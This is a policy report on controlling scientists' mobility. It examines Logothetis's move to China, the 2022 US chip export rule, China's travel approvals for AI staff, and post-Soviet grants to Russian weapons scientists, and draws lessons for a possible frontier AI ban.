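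In early 2018, a court issued a penalty order against Logothetis and two staff members over the alleged mistreatment of animals. A penalty order imposes a sentence without a trial and becomes final unless the accused objects. Logothetis appealed. The Max Planck Society, which runs the institute, then barred him from performing or supervising animal experiments until the case was over. The ban included the rodent work he had switched to, although others in his department could continue it.

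In August 2018, Europe's and America's neuroscience societies protested in the *FENS-SfN Joint Statement on the Treatment of Professor Nikos Logothetis* (2018), saying that scientists facing unfounded attacks should be able to count on their institutes. The Max Planck Society (2018) replied that Logothetis alone had decided to end the primate research, against its advice, and that it had paid for his lawyers and his family's security. It also said that it had found management failings in his department and had suspended him from his management duties only after he refused to step aside.

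The court dismissed the case on December 19, 2018, about three weeks before the trial was due to start, and the society restored his duties. Thirteen months later he announced that he was moving to China.

### The institute in Shanghai

Logothetis became co-director of the new International Center for Primate Brain Research, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside Mu-ming Poo, one of China's leading brain researchers. Scientists at Poo's institute had cloned two macaques in January 2018, and that July they opened a primate research base in Shanghai's Songjiang district (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2018). China was already investing heavily in the field while Logothetis was still fighting his penalty order in Tübingen.

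A Chinese Academy of Sciences job notice, *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021), gives the best picture of what Logothetis was offered. It promised five MRI scanners, two of them vertical machines designed for primates, along with an electronics workshop, a machine shop, and permanent engineers and programmers. Logothetis would direct these facilities. China could also provide monkeys, which were becoming scarce elsewhere. Most monkeys in American laboratories had come from Chinese farms until February 2020, when China banned the export of wild animals and began requiring government approval for research exceptions.

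Accounts differ on who moved to China with Logothetis. *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020), published by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, said that several colleagues would join him with their families. *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026), published by his Chinese employer, CEBSIT, said that he brought his "entire research team" in 2021.

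The second version is probably too strong. In January 2021 the new institute was still advertising for the heads of both workshops, MRI specialists and programmers, which would be odd if all the technical staff had come from Tübingen. The speaker profile *Henry Evrard* shows that Evrard, a neuroscientist from the Tübingen institute, took a senior post in Shanghai while holding others in New York and Tübingen. Logothetis himself moved gradually and was still packing up his German laboratory in July 2021.

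Logothetis could take some of the team's know-how to Shanghai without the people who had produced it. According to the job notice, new work would have to build on software his engineers and scientists had developed over two decades, which candidates could receive on request. The notice also listed about two dozen technical papers. A new engineer in Shanghai could therefore start from the German group's methods, with Logothetis there to explain them.

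Since then, according to CEBSIT, he has given crucial support to the development of China's first vertical MRI system and has contributed his intellectual property. But this claim comes from the announcement of a prize that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was awarding to its own employee, and the announcement gives no details of his contribution or the machine's performance. Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys without him, and The Economist attributes most of the growth of primate research in East Asia to domestic programs. He probably sped up one part of a field in which China was already advancing quickly.

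### Law, hostility and the employer

German law did not prohibit Logothetis's research. DW noted that the final judgment in a similar case in Bremen in 2014 indicated that such experiments were lawful. The Max Planck Society said it would continue to fund work on primates. Stefan Treue, a neuroscientist in Göttingen, was still experimenting on monkeys in 2021 under the same national law. By the time Logothetis announced his departure, he faced no charges and had regained his duties.

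He gave up primate research three years before the penalty order, because of the campaign and what he saw as weak support from his employer. The prosecution probably contributed to his decision to emigrate rather than only change topic, since it led the society to bar him from all animal experiments. It also showed that a scientist could stop working on primates, as the activists demanded, and still be prosecuted. Future rules may have worried him too, because the European Union wants to end all animal research eventually, though it has set no date.

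In *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, an article for the animal rights group PETA, Toliver accused Logothetis of trying to dodge public scrutiny. This judges the same motive more harshly, since it also treats public pressure as the cause of his move. Logothetis has more recently emphasized what attracted him to China. When he accepted the Chinese prize in 2026, he said that it was easier to assemble a multidisciplinary team there than in the West. Prize winners tend to praise their hosts, but his explanation is credible because the institute has five scanners.

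### Why one laboratory moved and a field did not

The stem cell laws were much stricter than the restrictions Logothetis faced, yet no comparable move of a whole German stem cell laboratory is on record. One reason is that stem cell biologists could still do acceptable work in Germany with animal and adult cells. Logothetis tried working with rodents instead, but then temporarily lost the right to work on those as well. Another reason is that China was building an institute that needed someone with his skills. The stem cell researchers who left Germany seem to have left individually, mostly for ordinary jobs in several countries, many of them German allies.

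Access to equipment and animals also mattered. A wealthy government can buy MRI scanners, and China had more research monkeys than Germany. But the advanced chips that a frontier AI laboratory needs are much harder for China to obtain.

Germany lost many papers but few well-known scientists because of its stem cell laws. Logothetis's departure was famous, but he gave up primate research in 2015 and did not move until 2021. A study that followed German neuroscientists for five years after the 2014 footage would have recorded him as having stayed and changed topic.

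## The 2022 US chip rule and China's travel limits on AI staff

German criminal law came to cover professors' dealings with foreign laboratories partly by accident, but the United States and China have since deliberately tried to control technical staff. From October 2022, Americans needed a license to help make advanced chips in China. By 2026, some leading AI staff in China needed permission to go abroad. Both rules apply to individuals, but an American engineer can still move to Shanghai and take other work there, while a Chinese engineer on the government's list needs approval even to attend a conference abroad.

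### How the US rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule on October 7, 2022. Most of it covered goods, mainly advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. The part on people took effect on October 12.

Export controls usually follow the item. An American etching machine may need a license to go to a factory in China, and so may some foreign machines that contain American technology, but a machine with little American content may not. BIS closed part of this gap by restricting the people who handle such machines. A "US person" now needed a license to ship, transfer or service equipment for an advanced chip factory in China, even if nothing about the equipment was American. BIS defined an advanced factory by what it makes:

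- logic chips, which do calculations, with a 16/14-nanometer process or a finer one, or with three-dimensional transistors
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly its features are packed, of 18 nanometers or less
- flash storage with 128 or more layers of memory cells

The 2022 rule's definition of "US person" included citizens, permanent residents, refugees with protected status, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa was therefore covered while in California but not after moving back to China, while an American citizen was covered in both places.

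BIS said it would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories and would judge foreign-owned factories case by case. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The legal basis was somewhat strained. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate what Americans do, "wherever located", in connection with nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. BIS reasoned that advanced chips help countries develop such weapons. That is true, but most of a chip factory's output goes into phones, computers and data centers. No court appears to have tested the argument.

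The rule never made it illegal simply to work at a Chinese chip company. BIS explained on October 28 that it was concerned with people who authorize shipments or who deliver or service equipment, not with clerical staff. In 2023 it exempted people working for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries. But most companies had reacted before either announcement.

### The first weeks and the reports of a mass exit

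Within a week of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that American toolmakers, including KLA and Lam Research, had pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash storage. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, told its US staff on October 12 to stop serving customers in China. The instruction also covered its foreign employees in the United States. The Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work, according to the South China Morning Post. Later in October, the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

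The best early count of those at risk also came from the Wall Street Journal, which found 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. Most had spent years working in Silicon Valley before moving to China. The count left out ordinary engineers and unlisted companies such as YMTC, so more people were affected, but nobody has published a reliable total.

In the documented cases, companies suspended or reassigned people while their lawyers read the rule, and some of those people later left. These cases do not support a Chinese-language Twitter thread, widely shared in English translation in October 2022, which claimed that every American executive and engineer in Chinese chip manufacturing had resigned in a single day and that the industry had collapsed. The departure of YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, is also doubtful evidence for that claim, because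 he had stepped down shortly before BIS issued the rule.

Gerald Yin, the founder of the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC, stayed at the company. AMEC's annual reports listed him as an American citizen until the report for 2024, which listed him as Chinese. Since China does not recognize dual nationality, he had evidently given up his American citizenship. He has not shown publicly that the rule was the reason, and the change came about two years after it. Other American citizens can do the same if another country will accept them as citizens, but the United States generally taxes people worth more than about $2 million on their unrealized gains when they renounce. Green-card holders can give up their cards by filing a form, though long-term holders may owe the same tax.

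### Whether Chinese companies replaced them

Chinese chipmakers kept advancing after the Americans left. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer main processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The manufacturing process was well past the rule's threshold. In early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that YMTC was selling flash storage with roughly 270 layers, about twice the rule's threshold.

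This is only weak evidence that companies replaced the people they lost. BIS restricted equipment at the same time, and Chinese factories had stockpiled machines, so nobody can separate the effect of losing American staff from the effects of these other factors. Progress might also have been faster with the American staff. Still, these products would be hard to explain if the companies had been permanently short of American expertise.

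The rule also missed people who mattered more than most of those it covered. Analysts often credit SMIC's progress to its co-chief executive Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who previously worked at TSMC and Samsung. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype in Shenzhen of the most advanced type of lithography machine, which ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. The rule does not apply to Taiwanese or Dutch citizens who live outside the United States. A similar rule for AI might miss fewer people, because frontier AI expertise is more concentrated in American companies than chip expertise was. However, many employees of those companies are not Americans.

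In May 2025, BIS applied a narrow version of the idea to AI. It warned that Americans may need a license to help train AI models for companies based in China if they know the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning would usually not apply to an engineer who trains a general-purpose chatbot in Beijing.

### From travel advice to travel approval

China's travel limits began in early 2025 as advice, with no formal ban. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based, told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. *China warns AI executives over US travel*, GZERO Media's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that officials feared travelers might reveal how far Chinese AI had come, and that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

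Reports of stricter treatment at DeepSeek followed within weeks. In March 2025 The Information reported that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. Few employees seem to have been affected, since The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* refers to a few prominent employees. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the start of the DeepSeek controls to 2026, which is probably a mistake.

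On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies now required some people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission.

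China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state-owned companies, who often have to hand in their passports. Extending these restrictions to private companies was unusual, as was the way officials chose people. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries the full Bloomberg story, officials add people to the restricted list based on how important they consider them to the country, and not only by rank or employer. Founders, researchers and executives had learned they were on the list. Its length is unknown, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not reply to questions.

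黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, cites a Bloomberg report of September 28 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. The report did not describe a total ban on leaving or establish whether the rule covered every restricted person's family. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule, and officials planned to lengthen the list over time. Controlling relatives' travel would make it harder for an executive to turn an approved business trip into emigration, because the family could not follow without permission.

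These reports all rely on anonymous sources, and the government has published no approval procedure for private AI staff. But the reports agree on the main points, and one case involved named companies and a public decision. Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion, but China blocked the purchase in April 2026. ThePrint cites a Financial Times report that the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while investigating the deal.

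Manus is the closest recent parallel to an AI company that escapes a national restriction by relocating. It moved its headquarters to Singapore, but the Chinese state still had power over its founders once they were back in China. A government can control a few founders this way much more easily than a whole engineering staff, most of whom could stay abroad.

### The exit decree of September 2026

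China has an official text on stopping people from leaving over technology, but it describes a different power from the one in the Bloomberg reports. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on July 31 that Premier Li Qiang had signed a decree on exit and entry, which took effect on September 15, 2026. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the Commerce Ministry or another national department may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave if that person violates rules on export control or on the import and export of technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

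An exit ban on the technology ground has no time limit, while bans on two other grounds in the same article last six months to three years. Article 6 requires the authorities to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to appeal, but lets them withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. National security is the usual reason for restricting AI researchers, so this exception could easily cover most of their cases.

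Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analyzed the decree for Chinese companies, conclude that the government can use it to stop someone only if there has been a violation, not merely because of the person's occupation or employer. They also conclude that the decree creates no general system of travel approval. If they are right, it cannot be the legal basis for the reported list of AI staff, which had existed for months and did not depend on anyone having broken a rule.

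AI researchers can take only limited comfort from their reading. The decree supplements an older law that already lets national departments bar citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests, even without a prior violation. The decree's own condition may also be easy to meet. Song and Guan advise companies to conduct export-control reviews before key employees join a foreign competitor, and to consider whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology. On that view, an engineer who moved to California with a training method in memory could have exported it illegally. The decree would then nearly ban emigration for anyone whose expertise is itself subject to export controls.

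They also distinguish a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's internal rules on approving travel and holding passports. They were writing about public officials, but the distinction also matters for DeepSeek's staff. An engineer whose employer holds their passport may be unable to travel even though no authority has issued an exit ban that a lawyer could challenge.

ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, had assured the public that the decree targeted illegal activity, not ordinary travelers. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, objected that officials can define security offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. He told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses the power only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China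 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). By early November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that advises on export controls, had looked for implementing rules and reported uses of the power and found neither.

### Effects on leaving and returning

Nobody has published a count of researchers whom the Chinese limits kept at home or deterred from returning. The 2025 conference data are too old to show either effect, since the authors had taken their jobs before the approval requirement. In June, *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China, but this was only days after Bloomberg's story, and most of them must have decided earlier.

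The Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's authors provides a partial baseline, because the last paper it covers is from April 2026. DeepSeek was the first company to face passport controls, so the study doesn't cleanly show conditions before the limits. Among authors who had trained in the United States, how long they stayed did not meaningfully predict whether they returned to China. If later papers include fewer people with American experience, the limits will be one possible cause.

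Detecting a drop in returns to China within a year requires a large sample. At the yearly rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort, about 22 of the roughly 1,250 Chinese-origin authors working in the United States in the 2025 sample would normally move to China in a year. If the limits halved that number to 11, the drop would probably be detectable.

For now, the likely effects can only be inferred from the incentives. Travel approval should reduce departures by people on the list, at least at first, but it could increase departures by people not yet on it. A doctoral student can still leave freely, and now has a reason to do so before becoming important enough to restrict. Bloomberg's reporters suggested that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers, and heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warned that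 the policy could backfire.

The limits should also discourage some researchers from returning to China. Someone who moved from California to Hangzhou in 2020 could expect to attend conferences abroad, visit friends and perhaps move back if the job went badly. A senior researcher who makes the same move today might be unable to do any of these, and their child at an American university might need official permission to return there after a vacation. The limits mainly deter the people China most wants, because it chooses whom to restrict by importance. A 27-year-old engineer could reasonably expect the government to take no interest. The travel limits therefore conflict with China's recruitment of scientists, which The Straits Times notes is a national priority.

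If the United States banned frontier AI, this deterrent would help it by discouraging some researchers from moving to China. A researcher who had led large training runs at an American laboratory would be an obvious candidate for China's list, and might prefer to move to London or take a permitted job at home. But the deterrent would not stop Chinese citizens from returning if their visas ran out and they had no other country to go to. Nor does it help the United States learn from China. Li, the Singapore analyst quoted by CNA, expects that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" of knowledge.

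### The right to leave

The two rules differ in what a person has to give up:

| | US chip rule of 2022 | China's travel approval |
|---|---|---|
| What requires permission | Supporting advanced chip production in China | Going abroad for any purpose |
| Who is covered | Everyone with US status, and anyone in the country | People the government selects, and some of their relatives |
| How to escape it | Give up US status and leave the country | No published way, apart from getting approval |
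| Published rules | Yes | No |

The most serious legal objection to China's travel limits is that they restrict the basic right to leave any country, including one's own, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives to everyone. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on the states that have ratified it, but permits restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

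The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, so a government that invoked the security exception to protect frontier AI would have to show more than that. Restrictions have to be proportionate and justified in the individual case, and an unpublished list with no stated reasons or appeal would almost certainly fail that test.

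The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a travel passport to a former rocket engineer because he had known state secrets. The court ruled for him, partly because someone who wants to reveal a secret can do so without leaving the country. This is convincing for a document or a line of code, but weaker for tacit knowledge, which passes mainly through months of working together. A defender of exit controls could argue that AI expertise is mostly tacit, but the same argument would justify barring any expert in any important technology from leaving.

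Exit controls can also fail to keep a researcher's skills from a rival country. In 1950 the United States stripped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of his security clearance on suspicion of communism. When he tried to go to China, the government stopped him because of what he knew, and kept him under restrictions for five years. It let him go in 1955 after negotiations with Beijing. Officials hoped his knowledge would be out of date by then. Much of it probably was, but he was still an able scientist, and five years of detention had given him a strong reason to work for China. He went on to lead its missile program.

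One moral argument for limiting departure, which does not depend on secrets, is that a country that paid for someone's education may have a claim to some of the benefit. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), the philosopher Gillian Brock defends short periods of compulsory service under certain conditions, while Michael Blake replies that a state has no right to hold people for their skills. Both are mainly concerned with poor countries that lose doctors. The argument applies poorly to the United States, which would be keeping people whose education other countries had often paid for, to stop them from using that education.

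### Objections to restricting the work

The American approach leaves the right to travel intact, and the objections to it are less severe. One objection is that it forces people to choose between their nationality and their livelihood. A Chinese-born American who had spent ten years building a chip company in Shanghai could do so legally until October 2022, then had days to stop much of the work. Defenders usually reply that citizenship carries duties as well as protection. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American living in France who had ignored a summons to testify in the United States. Such duties justify some restriction, but not such short notice. A law on AI could give people several months to leave their jobs.

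The US chip rule also burdens some Americans more than others. It applies to all of them, but those working in Chinese chip companies were mostly of Chinese origin. A vague rule would add to the fear of prosecution that many scientists of Chinese origin already felt after the China Initiative. BIS's guidance and exemptions partly addressed these problems, but they came after employers had withdrawn staff. A rule that defined the forbidden work narrowly from the start would do less damage.

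Limits on AI research raise a legal problem that limits on servicing chip machines do not, because much of the research consists of writing code and explaining ideas, which the US Constitution often protects as speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist organizations, while noting that people remained free to speak independently. By analogy, Congress could probably forbid an American to join a Chinese laboratory's training team, but a ban on publishing a paper that the laboratory might read would be much harder to defend.

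Newcomers may also avoid an immigration status that restricts them. A foreign engineer who gets a green card must follow the chip rule anywhere in the world. A Chinese or Indian AI researcher who expected a similar rule might stay on a temporary visa or choose Canada instead. This effect is probably smaller than that of exit controls, because a researcher can escape the rule by giving up the green card and leaving. Exit controls would block that escape, so the safest choice would be not to come at all.

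### What a democracy could attach to an AI ban

A democracy could add a restriction like the American one to a ban on frontier AI, but it could not impose a general requirement for exit approval without giving up the right to leave one's country, which it demands that other governments respect. Courts can take the passport of a person facing criminal charges, but they decide each case on evidence and subject to appeal, and this power would not stop researchers who had done nothing wrong from leaving.

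The lawful version would bar citizens and permanent residents from taking part in frontier training runs abroad without a license. Congress would have to state expressly that the rule applies abroad, which the published plan for the Sanders-Casar ban does not do. Unlike BIS, Congress would not need to stretch a law about weapons. The rule could define the forbidden activity by the size of the training run, exempt teaching, publication and smaller models, and expire unless Congress renewed it.

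A time limit would answer some of the moral objections without weakening security much, because knowledge of how to train a frontier model quickly becomes outdated. A 2022 US law set a precedent: it generally bars former intelligence officers who held certain posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months. A similar rule for AI researchers could apply only to those who had recently worked on the largest training runs, and they could learn of it before taking the job. Governments can also pay researchers to stay.

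Congress would have to decide whether an AI ban should cover work in allied countries. BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies in many friendly countries, which made sense because it wanted to slow down China. The same exemption in an AI ban would keep experts from working for a rival but let them continue the banned work in London, which would defeat the ban if its purpose was to stop frontier AI everywhere.

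Enforcement would depend on what people still wanted from the United States. It has no extradition treaty with China, so it could rarely punish someone who settled in China permanently. The threat of punishment would have more effect on people who had family or property in California or hoped to return. It would have the most effect on companies, which also responded fastest to the chip rule. ASML and YMTC acted within days or weeks, while Yin's change of nationality took years.

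A rule modeled on the one for chips would be weakest for the researchers most likely to end up in China. In the earlier hypothetical example, 350 of the 2,000 restricted researchers were of Chinese origin and on temporary visas. The rule would stop applying to any of them who lost their jobs and had to go home.

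## Keeping Russian weapons scientists at home after 1991

Governments can pay researchers to stay as well as forbid them to leave. The largest attempt to pay them began after the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, when Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would take jobs in Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea. The scientists' work was still legal, but their government could no longer afford it, so a whole field lost its income at about the same time, as frontier AI researchers might under a ban.

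### The fear in early 1992

CIA director Robert Gates told the Senate in January 1992 that nearly a million former Soviet citizens worked on producing nuclear weapons, and that one or two thousand of them could design one. Kosminsky quoted these figures in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (1992) and warned that the KGB's controls on the movement of military scientists had loosened. He wanted the United States to hire tens of thousands of Russians for joint research and to help track down any who sold their skills to hostile states. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the CIA also worried about biological weapons scientists, whose skills had no civilian counterpart.

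On February 14, 1992, Secretary of State James Baker visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. David Hoffman, who covered the trip for the Washington Post, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010) that the scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, handed Baker a long list of products his staff could make for Western investors, including artificial diamonds and fiber optics. The laboratory had no investors and no way to reach any. Three days later, Baker and President Yeltsin announced a center that would pay weapons scientists to do civilian research.

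### How the Moscow center paid scientists

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and it made its first grants in 1994. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, says the center had $283 million for projects by March 2001. About 45 percent came from the United States, 35 percent from the European Union and 13 percent from Japan. A smaller center in Kiev worked the same way.

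A team of scientists sent a proposal through their institute to their government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons. The center then passed it to the funders. In Washington, officials and outside scientists checked that the work had scientific merit and only peaceful uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, for example, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also generally wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team.

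The center paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, which kept their institutes from taking a share. Institutes could receive up to 10 percent of a project's cost for overhead. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. They could claim up to 220 days a year, for a maximum of about $4,800. But in 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects worked 100 days or fewer, and nearly half worked 50 or fewer. Still, 100 days' pay was more than an average Russian worker earned in a year.

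By 2009 the center had allocated $836 million and given grants to 73,152 people, Hoffman reports. Many of them had never worked on weapons. Schweitzer (2012), in *The life and legacy of Moscow’s science center*, puts the number of former weapons scientists at more than 30,000. Glenn Schweitzer, the center's first director and one of its main defenders, had no reason to understate the number.

### Visas under the 1992 Act

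The United States also offered permanent residence to a few of the scientists. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* let former Soviet citizens with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields apply without a job offer. The original limit was 750 visas over four years, not counting spouses and children. The Immigration and Naturalization Service's final regulation took effect in February 1997, a few months after those four years had ended, though an interim version had applied since October 1995. Congress revived the program in 2002 for another four years and raised the limit to 950.

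GAO cites estimates that the Soviet Union had 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed, so the program's limit of 750 visas could have covered at most 2.5 percent of them, and fewer than 750 may have come. But the program could still have been valuable if it had attracted some of the one or two thousand who could design a nuclear weapon.

Spector's *Emigre Soviet Scientists Remain Jobless in US Despite Experience* describes many émigrés who were unemployed or in jobs far below their training, even though forecasters had predicted a US shortage of scientists.

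### Ball and Gerber's survey

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber studied whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutions. Half had received Western grants. This share was high because the survey deliberately oversampled applicants to the Moscow center, and Ball and Gerber weighted the answers to correct for it.

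About a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which summarizes a talk Ball gave in 2004. Ball concluded that "the programs work". Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing than others.

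The difference of 13 percentage points may have other causes. Western funders chose among competing proposals, so the winners were probably more accomplished on average, with better prospects in Russia and more friends in the West. Such people had less reason to consider working in Iran even before they received money. It would be better to compare scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, but Ball's 25 percent figure combines unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied. Only about 70 of the 602 had applied and failed, which is too few for a precise estimate.

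*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper by Ball and Gerber on the same data, partly answers this objection. If grants merely identified able scientists, those with Russian grants should also have been less willing to work for rogue states, but they were not. This makes it less likely that ability explains the whole difference. It does not rule out an effect of Western contacts, which Russian grants would not measure. Russian grants were also relatively small, which alone could explain why they did not change scientists' minds.

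The way the survey was run could also have affected the answers. Gerber and Ball (2008) explain in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* that the State Department paid for it and that interviewers told respondents it would help evaluate Western aid. Scientists who hoped for another grant had a reason to deny any interest in North Korea, but someone who wanted the aid to continue might have exaggerated the danger. The interviewers also had to replace 130 people who were working abroad or in a distant place, about 15 percent of those they had tried to include, so the survey could not show why those people had gone.

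The survey also missed the institutes that mattered most, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its laboratories. The main sample came instead from institutes that did civilian as well as military research. Gerber and Ball later surveyed 600 people at closed biological institutes, but they had to hire the institutes' own employees as interviewers, and a scientist might hesitate to tell a colleague about an interest in working for Iran.

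If the grants nevertheless caused the whole difference, and the same effect held for all 30,000 weapons scientists whom the Moscow center paid, about 3,900 fewer people would have been willing to consider moving to a hostile state, at a cost of about $214,000 each. The cost of each departure prevented would be far higher, since most people who consider leaving never go. Whether that is expensive depends on who they were, because preventing one experienced bomb designer from moving could be worth more than the center's entire budget.

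### The few known moves and the many who changed jobs

Hoffman calls the extent of the brain drain "elusive", and nobody has published a reliable count of moves to hostile states, but some individual cases are known. In late 1992 Russian officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Russian engineers helped Iran's missile program. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency described a foreign expert who was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. According to one government, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. Newspapers identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, formerly of Chelyabinsk-70. He denied having worked on weapons and said his subject was using explosives to make tiny artificial diamonds, much like one of the products on Avrorin's list.

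These cases do not suggest a mass movement, but intelligence agencies may know of others, and a state building a bomb might need only a few people. Expertise could also spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* that concern had shifted toward foreigners who came to Russia for training. In 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg.

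Ordinary emigration was low despite the crisis. State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Ball. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), using Russian statistics, reports that slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's science sector from 1990 through 1993. Even if all of them were scientists or engineers, that was only about 0.2 percent a year of the nearly one million employed in Russian institutes in 1991. Chinese-origin AI researchers have left the United States at about ten times that yearly rate, though most of those who left were going home.

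The Russian statistics were incomplete, and many people went abroad on temporary contracts that could become permanent. About 100 of the Ioffe Institute's 1,200 scientists were abroad at any time. Some of the best scientists were among those who left. A Pentagon adviser told Issues in Science and Technology that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons program, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. He did not know how many had gone to countries of concern.

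Far more scientists stayed in Russia and found other work than emigrated. Employment of research specialists in the former Soviet Union fell by 44 percent between 1989 and 1993. The National Research Council concluded that these career changes damaged Russian science more than emigration did, because many of the most able young people went into business.

### Objections to the grants

Low emigration supports the complaint that Western governments paid many people who would never have gone to a hostile state. The best evidence comes from a related US Energy Department program. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that of 6,453 people paid on 97 projects, 54 percent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction and 15 percent were too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them keep younger scientists who might otherwise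 have moved to the United States or other Western countries.

The Energy Department rejected GAO's call to reassess the program, saying its own reviews had already justified the program. Senior staff at one US laboratory argued that age was a poor guide to risk because older weapons scientists could train younger ones. That is a reasonable argument for paying some young people at weapons institutes, but not for paying so many people without relevant experience. The need for the program had also fallen by 2007. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on nuclear security, called the Moscow center "a lifeline in the 1990s" in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, but laboratory officials told GAO they now saw little danger of scientists going to countries of concern.

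A more serious objection is that the grants helped weapons institutes survive. The center's agreements did not stop scientists from working on Russian nuclear weapons when they were not working on its projects, and auditors could check only the hours it paid for. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that the center's support for these institutes had probably undone any good it did. Congress also objected in 2008 when it learned that some institutes receiving American aid were working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

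Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, replied that Russian weapons institutes were a much smaller threat than the programs of Iran and North Korea. On this view, the center could succeed even if a physicist it funded spent most of the year on Russian warheads, because its purpose was to keep scientists from selling their expertise elsewhere. The argument was more persuasive when relations with Russia were good. The number of people paid is a poor measure of success, because the same grant could keep a scientist out of Iran and keep a Russian weapons laboratory open.

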